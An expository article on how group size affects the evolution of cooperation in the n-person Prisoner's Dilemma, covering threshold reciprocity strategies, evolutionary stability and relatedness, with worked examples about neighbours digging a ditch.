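# Group size and the evolution of cooperation in the n-person Prisoner's Dilemma

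## The game, the groups and the strategies

The n-person Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of n players does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Economists and political scientists use it to model shared tasks such as keeping the air clean, where everyone benefits from the result but each would rather leave the effort to others. In evolutionary game theory, players inherit their strategies, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. Theorists then ask whether selection, starting from some mixture of strategies, leads to a population that cooperates.

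When the same two players meet repeatedly, reciprocity can keep them cooperating, with each helping as long as the other does. In 1988 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that reciprocity works far less well in larger groups. Molander (1992), in *The Prevalence of Free Riding*, also found two-person games more favourable to cooperation than games with three or more players. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, put a rough number on the 1988 result, stating that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related. Such conclusions depend on the payoffs, how groups form and the strategies open to the players.

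### The game played once

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the two-person game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor offers each of two suspects freedom for confessing if the other stays silent. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint silence to joint confession. Silence is cooperation, and confession is defection. By convention, each player receives R when both cooperate and P when both defect, while a lone defector receives T and a lone cooperator receives S. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S.

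For the larger game, suppose that four neighbours own a meadow with a ditch that silts up every year. Any of them can spend 5 hours digging. Each neighbour's digging saves 12 hours of other work on the meadow, and the four share that saving equally, so a neighbour who digs gives up 5 hours and gets 3 back. The payoffs, in hours, depend on how many of the others dig:

| Number of others who dig | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
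|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a neighbour who digs | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Payoff to a neighbour who does not | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Not digging is always worth 2 hours more. If nobody digs everyone gets 0, and if everyone digs everyone gets 7.

Write V(C|k) for the payoff to a cooperator when k others cooperate, and V(D|k) for the payoff to a defector in the same position. Eriksson and Lindgren (2004), in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, follow Boyd and Richerson in placing three conditions on these payoffs. Both V(C|k) and V(D|k) rise with k. V(D|k) is greater than V(C|k) for every k. And whenever one player switches from defection to cooperation, the sum of all n payoffs goes up:

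(k + 1)V(C|k) + (n − k − 1)V(D|k + 1) > kV(C|k − 1) + (n − k)V(D|k)

The left side is the total for a group with k + 1 cooperators, and the right side is the total for a group with k. In the meadow, each extra digger adds 12 − 5 = 7 hours to the total.

These conditions exclude some familiar problems. A pasture, for example, may survive as long as the number of farmers grazing it stays within a certain limit, and any further restraint is wasted. A farmer whose restraint would be just enough to save the pasture may even gain by holding back, so defection is no longer the better choice in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the conditions better fit goods such as clean air and highway safety, where one more contribution always benefits everybody.

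The meadow is a case of the linear public goods game, the standard example in this literature. One act of cooperation costs the cooperator c and produces a total benefit b, which all n members share equally, the cooperator included. In a group with j cooperators everyone receives jb/n and each cooperator pays c. Hence

V(C|k) = (k + 1)b/n − c and V(D|k) = kb/n.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when b/n < c < b. The first inequality means that a player gains c − b/n by defecting, whatever the others do. The second means that each player gets more when everyone cooperates (b − c) than when everyone defects (0).

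Many of the later results use a different scale, on which full cooperation pays 1 and lone cooperation pays 0. To convert, subtract the lone cooperator's payoff, b/n − c, from every payoff, then divide by the distance between lone and full cooperation, which is b(1 − 1/n). The ranking of the strategies stays the same. Let P be the payoff on this scale when all defect, and T that of a lone defector among cooperators. Universal defection was worth 0 and a lone defector received b(1 − 1/n), so

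P = (c − b/n) / (b(1 − 1/n)) and T = 1 + P.

For the four neighbours, P is 2/9 and T is 11/9. P depends on group size as well as on b and c. With b at 12 and c at 5, P rises to about 0.35 in a group of ten and approaches 5/12 in very large groups. To keep P at 2/9 in a group of ten, each act of digging would have to produce nearly 17 hours of benefit instead of 12. Comparing group sizes at fixed P is therefore a different experiment from comparing them at fixed b and c.

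Eriksson and Lindgren let P and T vary separately. Their cooperators earn V(C|k) = k/(n − 1), and their defectors earn V(D|k) = (Tk + P(n − 1 − k))/(n − 1). The gain from defecting is then P + (T − P − 1)k/(n − 1), which is the same for every k only when T − P = 1, the case that Boyd and Richerson studied. If T − P is larger, the gain grows as more of the others cooperate. Eriksson and Lindgren allow any values with 0 < P < 1 < T < 2, but this range is slightly too wide for their own third condition. The first cooperator in a group of defectors changes the total from nP to T + (n − 2)P, which is an increase only if T is greater than 2P.

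### Why theorists expected larger groups to do worse

David Hume described the basic idea in 1739–40, also using a meadow. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the whole project collapses if he fails in his part, but a thousand cannot because each "would lay the whole burden on others". Mancur Olson built a theory on this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and in 1968 Garrett Hardin described the overuse of common resources in similar terms. Thomas Schelling's work of the 1970s added people who take part only if enough others do, so that one refusal can lead to more. In the linear game, the incentive to cooperate shrinks as the group grows. If only two neighbours shared the ditch, 5 hours of digging would return 6 hours to the digger, and there would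 be no dilemma. With three neighbours the return is 4 hours, and with a thousand it is 43 seconds.

That calculation holds the total benefit b fixed as the group grows. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Oliver and Marwell objected that the effect of group size depends on how the cost of a good changes with the number of people who share it. They agreed that larger groups should act less often when the cost rises with that number. When the cost hardly changes, they expected larger groups to act more often, because such groups have more resources and are more likely to contain a few members with the means and motive to start.

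### Repetition and threshold strategies

The ditch silts up every year, so the neighbours can make this year's digging depend on what happened last year. In the repeated game, the group plays another round after each one with continuation probability w. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1/(1 − w), or ten when w is 0.9.

Boyd and Richerson, Molander, and Eriksson and Lindgren all gave their players very simple rules. A player with threshold strategy s_k cooperates in the first round, and after that cooperates only while at least k of the other players do. So s_0 always cooperates. The strategy s_n always defects, because its threshold is higher than the number of other players, and by convention it defects even in the first round. The strict strategy s_(n-1) stops cooperating if anyone else defects, while players with lower thresholds are tolerant, meaning that they keep cooperating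 despite some defectors. In a group of two, s_1 is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, use the same kind of rule as their n-person tit for tat, but they count cooperators over the whole group, so their threshold is one higher than the k used here.

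Suppose the four neighbours play s_1, s_2, s_3 and s_4. In the first year everyone digs except the s_4 player. Each digger sees two others digging, which is too few for the s_3 player, who stops. In the second year the s_1 and s_2 players dig, and each sees one other digging, which is enough for s_1 but not for s_2. In the third year the s_1 player digs alone, loses 2 hours and stops, so nobody digs from the fourth year on.

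| Year | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 | s_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | digs, 4 | digs, 4 | digs, 4 | does not, 9 |
| 2 | digs, 1 | digs, 1 | does not, 6 | does not, 6 |
| 3 | digs, −2 | does not, 3 | does not, 3 | does not, 3 |
| 4 onwards | does not, 0 | does not, 0 | does not, 0 | does not, 0 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 13 | 18 |

One unconditional defector ended cooperation among three people who were all willing to dig, and the more patient they were, the less they gained. The defector did not do well either, since three years of full cooperation would have yielded 21 hours, with 7 more every year after that.

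The outcome changes if a second s_2 player replaces the s_3 player. The three who dig in the first year each see two others digging, which meets all three thresholds, so they keep digging for as long as the group lasts. The new player's greater tolerance sustains the digging, but it also lets the s_4 player free ride, earning 9 hours a year while each digger earns 4.

With these strategies, the number of cooperators never rises, so every group settles within a few rounds. Eriksson and Lindgren assume that the game goes on forever and count only the average payoff per round, which depends entirely on the settled pattern. On that measure, all four members of the first group score zero. In a game of limited length, the early years also count, so selection acts partly on the gap between 3 hours and 18 hours.

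### How groups form

In the basic model the players do not choose their partners. Each group is a random draw from a very large population, so a player's own strategy has no bearing on who the other members are. If a fraction x of the population plays a given strategy, the chance that exactly i of a player's n − 1 partners play it is the binomial probability

C(n − 1, i) x^i (1 − x)^(n − 1 − i),

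where C(n − 1, i) is the number of ways of choosing i partners out of n − 1. A strategy's fitness is its average payoff over all the groups that such draws can produce.

Suppose half the players in a population use s_2 and half use s_4, in groups of four that play ten rounds on average. An s_2 player has no s_2 partners with probability 1/8, one with 3/8, two with 3/8 and three with 1/8. With no such partner, the player digs once, alone, and loses 2 hours. With one, both dig once, and each gains 1 hour before they stop. With two, the threshold is met, so they keep digging and each gains 4 hours a round, or 40 on average. With three, they also keep digging, and each gains 7 hours a round, or 70 on average. The s_2 player's expected payoff is therefore just under 24 hours.

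Almost all of that comes from groups that meet the threshold. Going from no like-minded partners to one is worth 3 hours, while going from one to two is worth 39. For this reason, as Boyd and colleagues point out, calculating the fitness of a conditional strategy requires the probability of every possible group composition, not just the average number of cooperators. Those probabilities change quickly with group size. A strict player needs all its partners to be willing to cooperate. If nine players in ten are willing, the chance of this is 90 per cent in a pair, 73 per cent in a group of four and 39 per cent in a group of ten.

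### Withdrawal in pairs and in groups

A threshold player can respond to a defector only by ceasing to cooperate. With two players, only the defector loses the benefit of that cooperation. Richerson and Boyd gave everyday examples in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005): people stop inviting friends who never return a dinner invitation, and they change mechanics if the old one keeps overcharging.

In a group, a player who responds to defection by withdrawing cooperation harms cooperators and defectors alike. When the s_3 player stopped digging in the second year, each of the other three neighbours lost 3 hours, and two of those three had been digging. In a group of n with a single defector, only 1/(n − 1) of the harm that a withdrawal does to others falls on the defector, which is a third in a group of four and a ninth in a group of ten. The rest falls on the other cooperators, who cannot respond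 separately to the defector and to the player who reacted. They see only that fewer people are digging, and may stop too.

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, report a similar pattern in repeated laboratory experiments with a common resource. The first defections lead to others until contributions are close to zero, but contributions hold up if players can punish individual defectors. The decline is consistent with the threshold account but doesn't prove it, because contributions would also fall if players were learning that defecting earns them more.

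A blog post, *The role of reciprocity* (2012), objects that this is the wrong picture of reciprocity in large groups. It argues that most reciprocal relationships involve two people, and that many overlapping pairs can spread cooperation through a whole society. This is a fair point about societies, and it limits what the n-person game can represent. A neighbour who never digs may well find that nobody will lend him a tractor. The others can withhold that benefit from him alone, but a player with a threshold strategy cannot single out one person in this way.

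## 1981 to 1987: Testing a population against one rare mutant at a time

A strategy that does well in one group may do badly in another, so studying one group is not enough to determine which strategies will spread. Theorists therefore study whole populations, adding one new strategy at a time. According to Eriksson and Lindgren (2006), in *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, Boyd and Richerson, and Molander, assumed that selection either drives a mutant to extinction or carries the population to a new resident strategy before the next mutant appears. This assumption, the infrequent-mutation limit, reduces evolution to a series of payoff comparisons.

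### The test and the replicator equation

The procedure has five steps.

1. Start with a resident population at rest, meaning that all the strategies in it earn the same average payoff.
2. Add a mutant at very low frequency and work out which groups it will meet. If one player in a thousand is a mutant, a mutant in a group of four has only residents as partners 99.7 per cent of the time.
3. Compare the mutant's average payoff with the residents'. If they tie in groups where all the partners are residents, the few groups with two or more mutants decide.
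4. If the mutant earns less, selection removes it. If it earns more, it spreads until the population comes to rest again, and that population is the new resident.
5. Repeat with every other mutant. A resident population is evolutionarily stable if selection removes all of them.

The usual rule for selection is the replicator equation,

x_i′ = x_i · f_i / f̄,

where x_i is the share of the population that plays strategy i, f_i is that strategy's average payoff, f̄ is the average over the whole population, and x_i′ is the strategy's share in the next generation. A strategy that earns 10 per cent more than average therefore increases its share by 10 per cent. Fitness cannot be negative, so modellers add a constant to all payoffs where necessary. Eriksson and Lindgren replace only a tenth of the population in each generation, which slows the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes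 that Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak preferred a different rule for social applications. People switch strategies rather than die, they argued, and would presumably switch only to the most successful ones.

Take again the neighbours who play either s_2 or s_4, in groups that last ten years on average. A player's total, in hours, depends on how many of the three partners play s_2:

| Number of s_2 partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
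|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for an s_2 player | −2 | 1 | 40 | 70 |
| Total for an s_4 player | 0 | 3 | 6 | 90 |

When half the population plays s_2 and the other half plays s_4, s_2 players average 23.9 hours and s_4 players 14.6. Under the replicator equation, the share of s_2 then rises from 50 to 62 per cent in one generation.

If all the residents play s_2, they earn 70 hours each, while a rare s_4 mutant earns 90 and spreads. As it spreads, groups with three s_2 players to exploit become rarer. Selection stops when about 17 per cent of the population plays s_4 and everyone averages 55 hours. The next mutant will face this mixture. If all the residents play s_4 instead, a rare s_2 mutant loses 2 hours and dies out.

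### Tit for tat in pairs

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied this kind of reasoning to pairs in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs 1996) recounts that tit for tat won the first tournament, against 14 other programs, and a second with 62 entries. A tournament only shows how a strategy does against the other programs entered. Axelrod and Hamilton also asked whether any mutant could do better in a population where everyone already played tit for tat.

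Take permanent defection first. On the scale where full cooperation pays 1 and lone cooperation pays 0, two tit for tat players earn 1 in every round, or 1/(1 − w) in all. A permanent defector earns T in the first round and P in each later one, or T + wP/(1 − w). Tit for tat earns more when

w > (T − 1)/(T − P).

A mutant could also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. Against tit for tat it would earn T, then 0, then T again, which is less than tit for tat earns against itself when w > T − 1. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that if w satisfies both conditions, no mutant can earn more against tit for tat than tit for tat does. Axelrod's tournament payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give T = 5/3 and P = 1/3 on this scale. With these payoffs, tit for tat resists permanent defectors if pairs play more than two rounds on average, and alternating defectors if they play more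 than three.

Permanent defection passes the test too. With ten rounds on average, defectors earn 3.33 from one another, while a lone tit for tat player among them earns only 3 because it gets nothing in the first round. Axelrod and Hamilton argued that reciprocity could get started in small clusters. Two tit for tat players earn 10 each from playing together, so a tit for tat mutant does better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of its games is with another tit for tat player. Kinship could help because relatives often inherit the same strategy and have a genetic stake in each other's success. Clustering doesn't help defectors invade a tit for tat population, because a defector earns 4.67 from a tit for tat player and only 3.33 from another defector, while tit for tat players earn 10 from one another.

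### Unconditional cooperators and neutral drift

Unconditional cooperators are harder for tit for tat to keep out. When everybody cooperates, they behave just like tit for tat players and earn the same payoff, so selection favors neither strategy. In a finite population, random changes in their shares, called neutral drift, can make unconditional cooperators common enough for defectors to invade by exploiting them. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because the defectors could not have entered without the unconditional cooperators.

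How far the drift must go depends on the payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs and ten rounds on average, a rare defector earns more than the cooperators once over 44 per cent of them cooperate unconditionally. But as defectors spread, the share of unconditional cooperators falls, and the remaining tit for tat players may be numerous enough to drive the defectors out. If one follows the replicator equation in small steps, defectors take over only when unconditional cooperators start at more than 89 per cent. Between 44 and 89 per cent, defectors increase for a while and then vanish. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, mentions that Joel Peck and Marcus Feldman had found such a temporary invasion in 1986. To predict the next resident, one therefore has to follow selection until it stops.

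There are similar routes back to cooperation. Suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, earns as much among permanent defectors as they do. If it becomes common through drift, a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds can get it to cooperate. García and van Veelen report that, when the game is long enough and players may use any strategy, every population that resists direct invasion has some indirect route out. In their simulations, cooperation and defection repeatedly replaced each other.

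### Boyd and Lorberbaum, and the reply from mistakes

Axelrod and Hamilton described tit for tat as evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, concluded that neither tit for tat nor any other pure strategy is, a pure strategy being one that never chooses its moves at random. The two papers used different standards. Write E(i, j) for the payoff to strategy i when it plays j. Axelrod and Hamilton required that no mutant j earn more against the resident i than i earns against itself, so ties were allowed. The biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of evolutionary stability requires more. For every mutant j,

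E(i, i) > E(j, i), or else E(i, i) = E(j, i) and E(i, j) > E(j, j).

Tit for tat fails the test because unconditional cooperators tie with it in both comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every strategy in the repeated game has some mutant that ties with it in this way, because a mutant can always differ from the resident strategy only in situations that never arise when the two play each other.

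Brembs gives an example that needs no drift. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it ties with tit for tat as long as everyone cooperates. Suppose recurring mutation keeps a few suspicious tit for tat players in the population. When one meets an ordinary tit for tat player, the two take turns defecting. When one meets tit for two tats, the first defection goes unpunished and both players cooperate from the second round on. With Axelrod's payoffs and ten rounds on average, tit for two tats earns 9 from this encounter and tit for tat earns 7.9, so selection favours tit for two tats. Other rare strategies give tit for tat the advantage, such as one that defects every second round and so never provokes tit for two tats. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that combinations of mutants can displace any pure strategy if w is greater than the smaller of (T − 1)/(T − P) and P. With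 Axelrod's payoffs, this condition is met when games average more than one and a half rounds. In 1994 Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that choose some moves at random.

This example requires two different mutants to be present at the same time, which cannot happen in the infrequent-mutation limit. If tit for two tats arrived alone, it would earn the same payoff as the resident strategy, and its frequency would change only by drift.

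Boyd qualified the result himself in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989). If players sometimes defect or cooperate by accident, every possible sequence of moves will occasionally occur, so strategies that would otherwise tie are likely to earn different amounts. A pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every sequence, and Boyd showed that a modified tit for tat meets this condition.

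After one accidental defection, two players using ordinary tit for tat take turns defecting until the next mistake, although the injured player would do better to ignore the first defection. In a very long game, even rare mistakes reduce their average payoff to that of players who move at random, which is 2.25 a round with Axelrod's payoffs. In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) studied contrite tit for tat, a variant whose players keep track of who is in good standing. A player who defects by accident accepts one defection in return and keeps cooperating, so mutual cooperation resumes. The strategy works less well when players misperceive each other's moves, because they may then disagree about who is at fault.

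Mistakes do not tip the balance towards cooperation, however. Permanent defection also meets Boyd's condition.

Stability is also easier to achieve if the model allows fewer mutant strategies. Molander found stable populations in 1992, despite Boyd and Lorberbaum's result, because he tested threshold strategies only against other threshold strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the significance of such results depends on whether the restriction is plausible.

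### Joshi extends the test to groups

N. V. Joshi, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, had already extended tit for tat from pairs to groups in April 1987. Joshi's players form groups at random from an infinite population and use the threshold strategies s_1 to s_(n-1). Joshi first tested each strategy against players who always defect.

The strict strategy, s_(n-1), gives the simplest result. A strict player forgoes the gain from defecting in the first round. In return it earns 1 instead of P in every later round, but only if all n − 1 partners are strict as well. If a share x of the population is strict, this happens with probability x^(n − 1). Strict players and defectors therefore earn the same when

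x^(n − 1) · (1 − P) · w/(1 − w) = P + x(T − P − 1).

The left side is the expected gain from continued cooperation, since w/(1 − w) is the expected number of rounds after the first. The right side is the average gain from defecting in the first round. The strict players take over above this threshold frequency, and the defectors take over below it.

If x is 1, group size drops out of the equation, and a strict population resists defectors when w > (T − 1)/(T − P), exactly as in a pair. But larger groups need a higher share of strict players to reach that state. In one of Joshi's examples, with T about 1.18, P about 0.29 and five rounds on average, the threshold is 30 per cent in groups of three and 44 per cent in groups of four. The same equation gives 10 per cent for pairs and 75 per cent for groups of ten. Joshi kept P and T fixed as groups grew. If b and c were fixed instead, P would rise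 and the threshold would climb faster.

Tolerant strategies, such as s_2 in the meadow, never eliminate the defectors, but above a certain frequency they can coexist with them. The two rows of totals for the neighbours show why. An s_2 player does better than an s_4 player only with exactly two s_2 partners, because only then does one more digger determine whether the digging continues. With fewer s_2 partners the work stops anyway, and with three it continues without the extra digger.

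A tolerant strategy can spread among defectors from a smaller share of the population than a strict one. In the meadow, s_2 spreads once it reaches 15 per cent, while s_3 needs 32 per cent. The difference is larger in one of Joshi's groups of five, where s_1 needs 3 per cent and the strict strategy needs 51 per cent.

Group size still matters when players tolerate some defection. Joshi considered players who keep cooperating if at least half of their partners do. The highest possible chance of having exactly the required number of like-minded partners is 31 per cent for three out of six and 25 per cent for five out of ten. The range of payoffs that allows these players to coexist with defectors therefore narrows as groups grow.

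Joshi also asked whether a stricter mutant could enter a mixture of tolerant players and defectors. If so, a population might begin with a tolerant strategy, which needs few players to get started, and then become stricter until no defectors were left. But in groups of three and four, stricter mutants always failed when the game had a constant chance of continuing. In the meadow example, an s_3 mutant with two s_2 partners and one defector stops digging after the first year, and the others soon stop as well. The mutant earns about 9 hours, while another s_2 player in its place would have earned 40. Joshi found that the whole sequence could work, but only when every group played the same fixed number of rounds and the payoffs fell within a very narrow range.

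## 1988: Boyd and Richerson on reciprocity in larger groups

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson published *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* in 1988, a year after Joshi's article. They used the same kind of threshold strategies as Joshi and worked out how much it would help cooperation evolve if relatives tended to end up in the same group.

For reciprocity to evolve, a few reciprocators must be able to increase in a population of defectors, and a population of reciprocators must be able to keep defectors out. Between two players, a long game makes both easy. In a large group, a long game still lets strict reciprocators keep defectors out, but it does very little to help them increase when they are rare.

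Boyd and colleagues give two reasons why showing that cooperation would last does not explain how human populations came to cooperate. Reciprocity seems to be very rare among other primates, so our ancestors probably began without it. And when people meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other, almost any behaviour can persist once it is common, including spiteful behaviour.

The same strategy can even be altruistic when it is rare and self-interested when it is common. In *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (Boyd and Schonmann 2019), a rare reciprocator is an altruist because it loses fitness by cooperating first, benefits the defectors in its group and gets nothing back. Once reciprocators are common, they do better than a defector, so cooperating is no longer a sacrifice.

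### Strict reciprocators can keep defectors out

If all four neighbours play the strict strategy s_3, each gains 7 hours a year for as long as the group lasts. If one of them is a defector instead, he gains 9 hours in the first year and nothing afterwards, because the other three stop digging. He therefore gains more by defecting only if the group lasts less than 1.3 years on average. With a thousand neighbours and the same b and c, the defector gains almost 12 hours in the first year, and the threshold rises to only 1.7 years.

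In general, a strict population resists defectors when w > (T − 1)/(T − P), as Joshi found. In the linear game T is 1 + P, so the condition becomes

w > P = (c − b/n) / (b(1 − 1/n)).

As n grows, P rises towards c/b, which is less than 1. Strict reciprocity can therefore persist in a group of any size if the game is long enough, and the required length hardly changes once groups have more than a few members. Suppose, in an example that is not Boyd and Richerson's, that b is 1.5 and c is 1. The game must then last more than 1.5 rounds on average in a pair and 2.7 in a group of ten, and an average of three rounds is enough for a group of any size.

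Group size matters so little under strict reciprocity because a defection by any member ends all cooperation, as it would between Hume's two neighbours. The defector then loses b − c in every later round, however large the group is.

Strictness also makes the group fragile. Suppose each player fails to cooperate by accident one time in a hundred. Ten players then get through a round without an accident 90 per cent of the time, but fifty players only 61 per cent of the time. With w at 0.99, cooperation among fifty strict players has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving from one round to the next. This is below P, which is 66 per cent for a group of that size, so defectors can invade. In a group of ten, strict players would still keep them out.

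As in pairs, more tolerant cooperators can drift into a strict population. With w at 0.99 and no accidents, a rare defector does better than the residents once unconditional cooperators make up more than 66 per cent of the population in pairs, but only 36 per cent in groups of ten. Players who tolerate just one defector would have to reach 89 per cent in groups of ten before a rare defector did better, because a single strict partner is enough to end the whole group's cooperation.

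### Tolerant reciprocators end up living with defectors

If the threshold is n − 2 or lower, a lone defector can free ride in every round. It earns c − b/n more per round than players in groups without a defector, and this advantage accumulates over a longer game. A population of only tolerant reciprocators therefore cannot keep defectors out at any value of w.

But the defectors need not take over completely, as the example of s_2 in the meadow showed. In *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) credit both Joshi and the 1988 paper with the finding that tolerant reciprocators typically settle into a stable mixture with defectors. The more defectors a strategy tolerates, the fewer cooperators the mixture contains.

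To find such a mixture, compare a reciprocator with threshold k to a defector who has the same partners. Let q be the chance that exactly k of the n − 1 partners are reciprocators, and Q the chance that more than k are. The two strategies earn the same when

q · ((k + 1)b/n − c) · w/(1 − w) = (c − b/n) · (1 + Q · w/(1 − w)).

The left side is the reciprocator's expected gain from groups that keep cooperating only because of that player. The right side is the cost of cooperating in rounds where it doesn't affect what the others do, namely the first round and any later rounds that the group would have reached anyway.

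The equation usually has either no solution or two. The lower solution is the share of the population that reciprocators need in order to spread, and the higher one is the share at which they settle. For neighbours whose groups last twenty years on average, the results are:

| Strategy | Share needed to spread | Share at which it settles | Average total per player, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | 4% | 25% | 21 |
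| s_2 | 10% | 85% | 111 |
| s_3 (strict) | 25% | 100% | 140 |

The strategy that spreads most easily, s_1, produces the least cooperation. With it, three players in four are defectors, and the average player gets less than a sixth of what full cooperation would yield. Boyd and colleagues compare this kind of outcome to public radio in the United States, where a small fraction of listeners pay and most listen for free.

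Tolerance is less useful when the benefits of cooperation are modest. With b at 1.5 and c at 1, seven members of a group of ten must cooperate before the cooperators make a net gain. If the game lasts 100 rounds on average, players who tolerate one defector must make up 56 per cent of the population to spread, and their share settles at 77 per cent. Strict players need 64 per cent to spread, so tolerating one defector lowers the threshold by only 8 percentage points. Players who tolerate two or more defectors cannot coexist with defectors in a game of this length. Molander made mixtures of cooperators and free riders his main subject in 1992.

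### Why a few strict reciprocators cannot spread

If everyone in the population initially defects and groups are still drawn at random, selection removes a rare reciprocator whatever its threshold. In the limit of infrequent mutation, universal defection is therefore stable in groups of every size, including pairs. Group size does affect how common reciprocators must become, through chance or some other force, before selection favours them.

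For strict players, this share follows from Joshi's condition. Written in terms of b and c, with p as the share of the population that is strict, it says that strict players do better than defectors when

p^(n − 1) · (b − c) · w/(1 − w) > c − b/n.

The threshold frequency is therefore

p* = [(c − b/n)(1 − w) / (w(b − c))]^(1/(n − 1)).

The next table compares persistence with spread for b = 1.5 and c = 1. Like the other figures here, its numbers are worked examples and do not come from the 1988 paper.

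| Group size | Average rounds needed to keep defectors out | Share of strict players needed to spread when w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 34% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 20 | 2.85 | 81% |
| 50 | 2.94 | 92% |

When w is 0.99, the game lasts 100 rounds on average. In groups of fifty, strict players need less than a thirtieth of that length to keep defectors out, but even with 100 rounds they cannot spread until they make up 92 per cent of the population.

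Group size enters the formula in two places. A cooperator's own share of the benefit, b/n, shrinks as the group grows, so the amount a player loses by cooperating in the first round rises from 0.25 in a pair to 0.85 in a group of ten. This accounts for little of the increase in p*. If the loss stayed at 0.25, strict players in groups of ten would need 56 per cent instead of 64. Most of the increase comes from the exponent, because every additional partner might be a defector.

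The exponent also weakens the effect of longer games. If the number of rounds after the first increases tenfold, p* falls to a tenth of its value in a pair, but only from 64 to 49 per cent in a group of ten. Lowering it to 10 per cent would take 1.7 billion rounds after the first in the larger group, compared with five in a pair. Raising the benefit has a similarly weak effect. With b at 5 instead of 1.5, and 100 rounds on average, strict players in groups of ten must still make up 48 per cent of the population.

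The threshold also depends on how the strategy is inherited. The formula assumes that offspring copy a single parent. Joshi worked out the case where each individual carries two copies of the relevant gene and mates at random. If reciprocity is recessive, so that only individuals with two copies of the gene for it reciprocate, that gene must reach a frequency equal to the square root of p*, or 80 per cent when p* is 64 per cent. If it is dominant, so that one copy is enough, the gene needs a frequency of only 40 per cent for the same p*.

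People in experiments face a related difficulty, since they too must guess whether their partners will cooperate. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept the condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium the same across group sizes. They still found less cooperation in larger groups, which they attributed to greater strategic uncertainty.

### How much relatedness helps

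Axelrod and Hamilton had used clustering and kinship to explain how reciprocity could get started in pairs. A similar explanation might work for groups. Joshi had called random grouping biologically unrealistic, because relatives often stay near each other and some animals recognise their kin.

Boyd and Richerson added relatedness r to their model by assuming that each of a rare reciprocator's n − 1 partners is also a reciprocator with probability r, independently of the others. All n − 1 partners are then reciprocators with probability r^(n − 1).

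Consider a rare strict player under this assumption. In the first round it can expect (n − 1)r of its partners to cooperate, so it earns (1 + (n − 1)r)b/n − c on average. If all the partners are strict too, it earns b − c in every further round. Nearly all defectors are in groups without a single reciprocator, and they earn 0. The strict player breaks even when

r^(n − 1) · (b − c) · w/(1 − w) = c − (1 + (n − 1)r)b/n.

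Take r = 0.25, the relatedness of half-siblings, and keep b at 1.5 and c at 1. In a pair, the strict player loses 0.0625 in the first round and has one chance in four of earning 0.5 in each later round. Half a further round is enough to break even. In a group of ten, the first round costs 0.5125, and the chance that all nine partners are strict is one in 262,144. The player now needs about 269,000 further rounds. For full siblings, r is 0.5, and the numbers are lower but grow in the same way:

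| Group size | Further rounds needed, r = 0.25 | Further rounds needed, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | none |
| 5 | 205 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 269,000 | 179 |
| 20 | 313 billion | 223,000 |

In large groups, repetition adds very little to the effect of kinship alone. If the game is played only once, cooperators can spread when r is greater than P, which is 0.33 in a pair and 0.63 in a group of ten. Playing an average of 100 rounds lowers the required r to 0.005 in the pair but only to 0.52 in the group of ten, whose members would still have to be more closely related than full siblings.

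In the same group of ten with r at 0.25, a tolerant player who keeps cooperating as long as six others do needs about 700 further rounds instead of 269,000, because tolerant players can profit in many groups where a strict player would stop cooperating. Seven hundred rounds is still a long game, and tolerant reciprocators cannot drive out the defectors afterwards.

These calculations treat an individual's partners as independent of one another. In their 2019 paper, Boyd and Schonmann call this assumption inadequate, because the processes that make group members related do not act on each member separately. If one member of your group has inherited a gene from the same ancestor as you, the others are more likely to have inherited it too. Assuming independence therefore underestimates, sometimes badly, the chance that a group contains enough reciprocators.

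Suppose, as an extreme case, that a rare strict player's nine partners are either all strict, with probability 0.25, or all defectors, with probability 0.75. Average relatedness is the same as before, but the player now needs only about four further rounds to break even. Real groups fall between this case and one in which partners' strategies are completely independent, so r alone does not determine whether reciprocity will spread. In later models by Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, tolerant strategies can spread at modest relatedness, but strategies that require nearly everyone to cooperate still need high relatedness.

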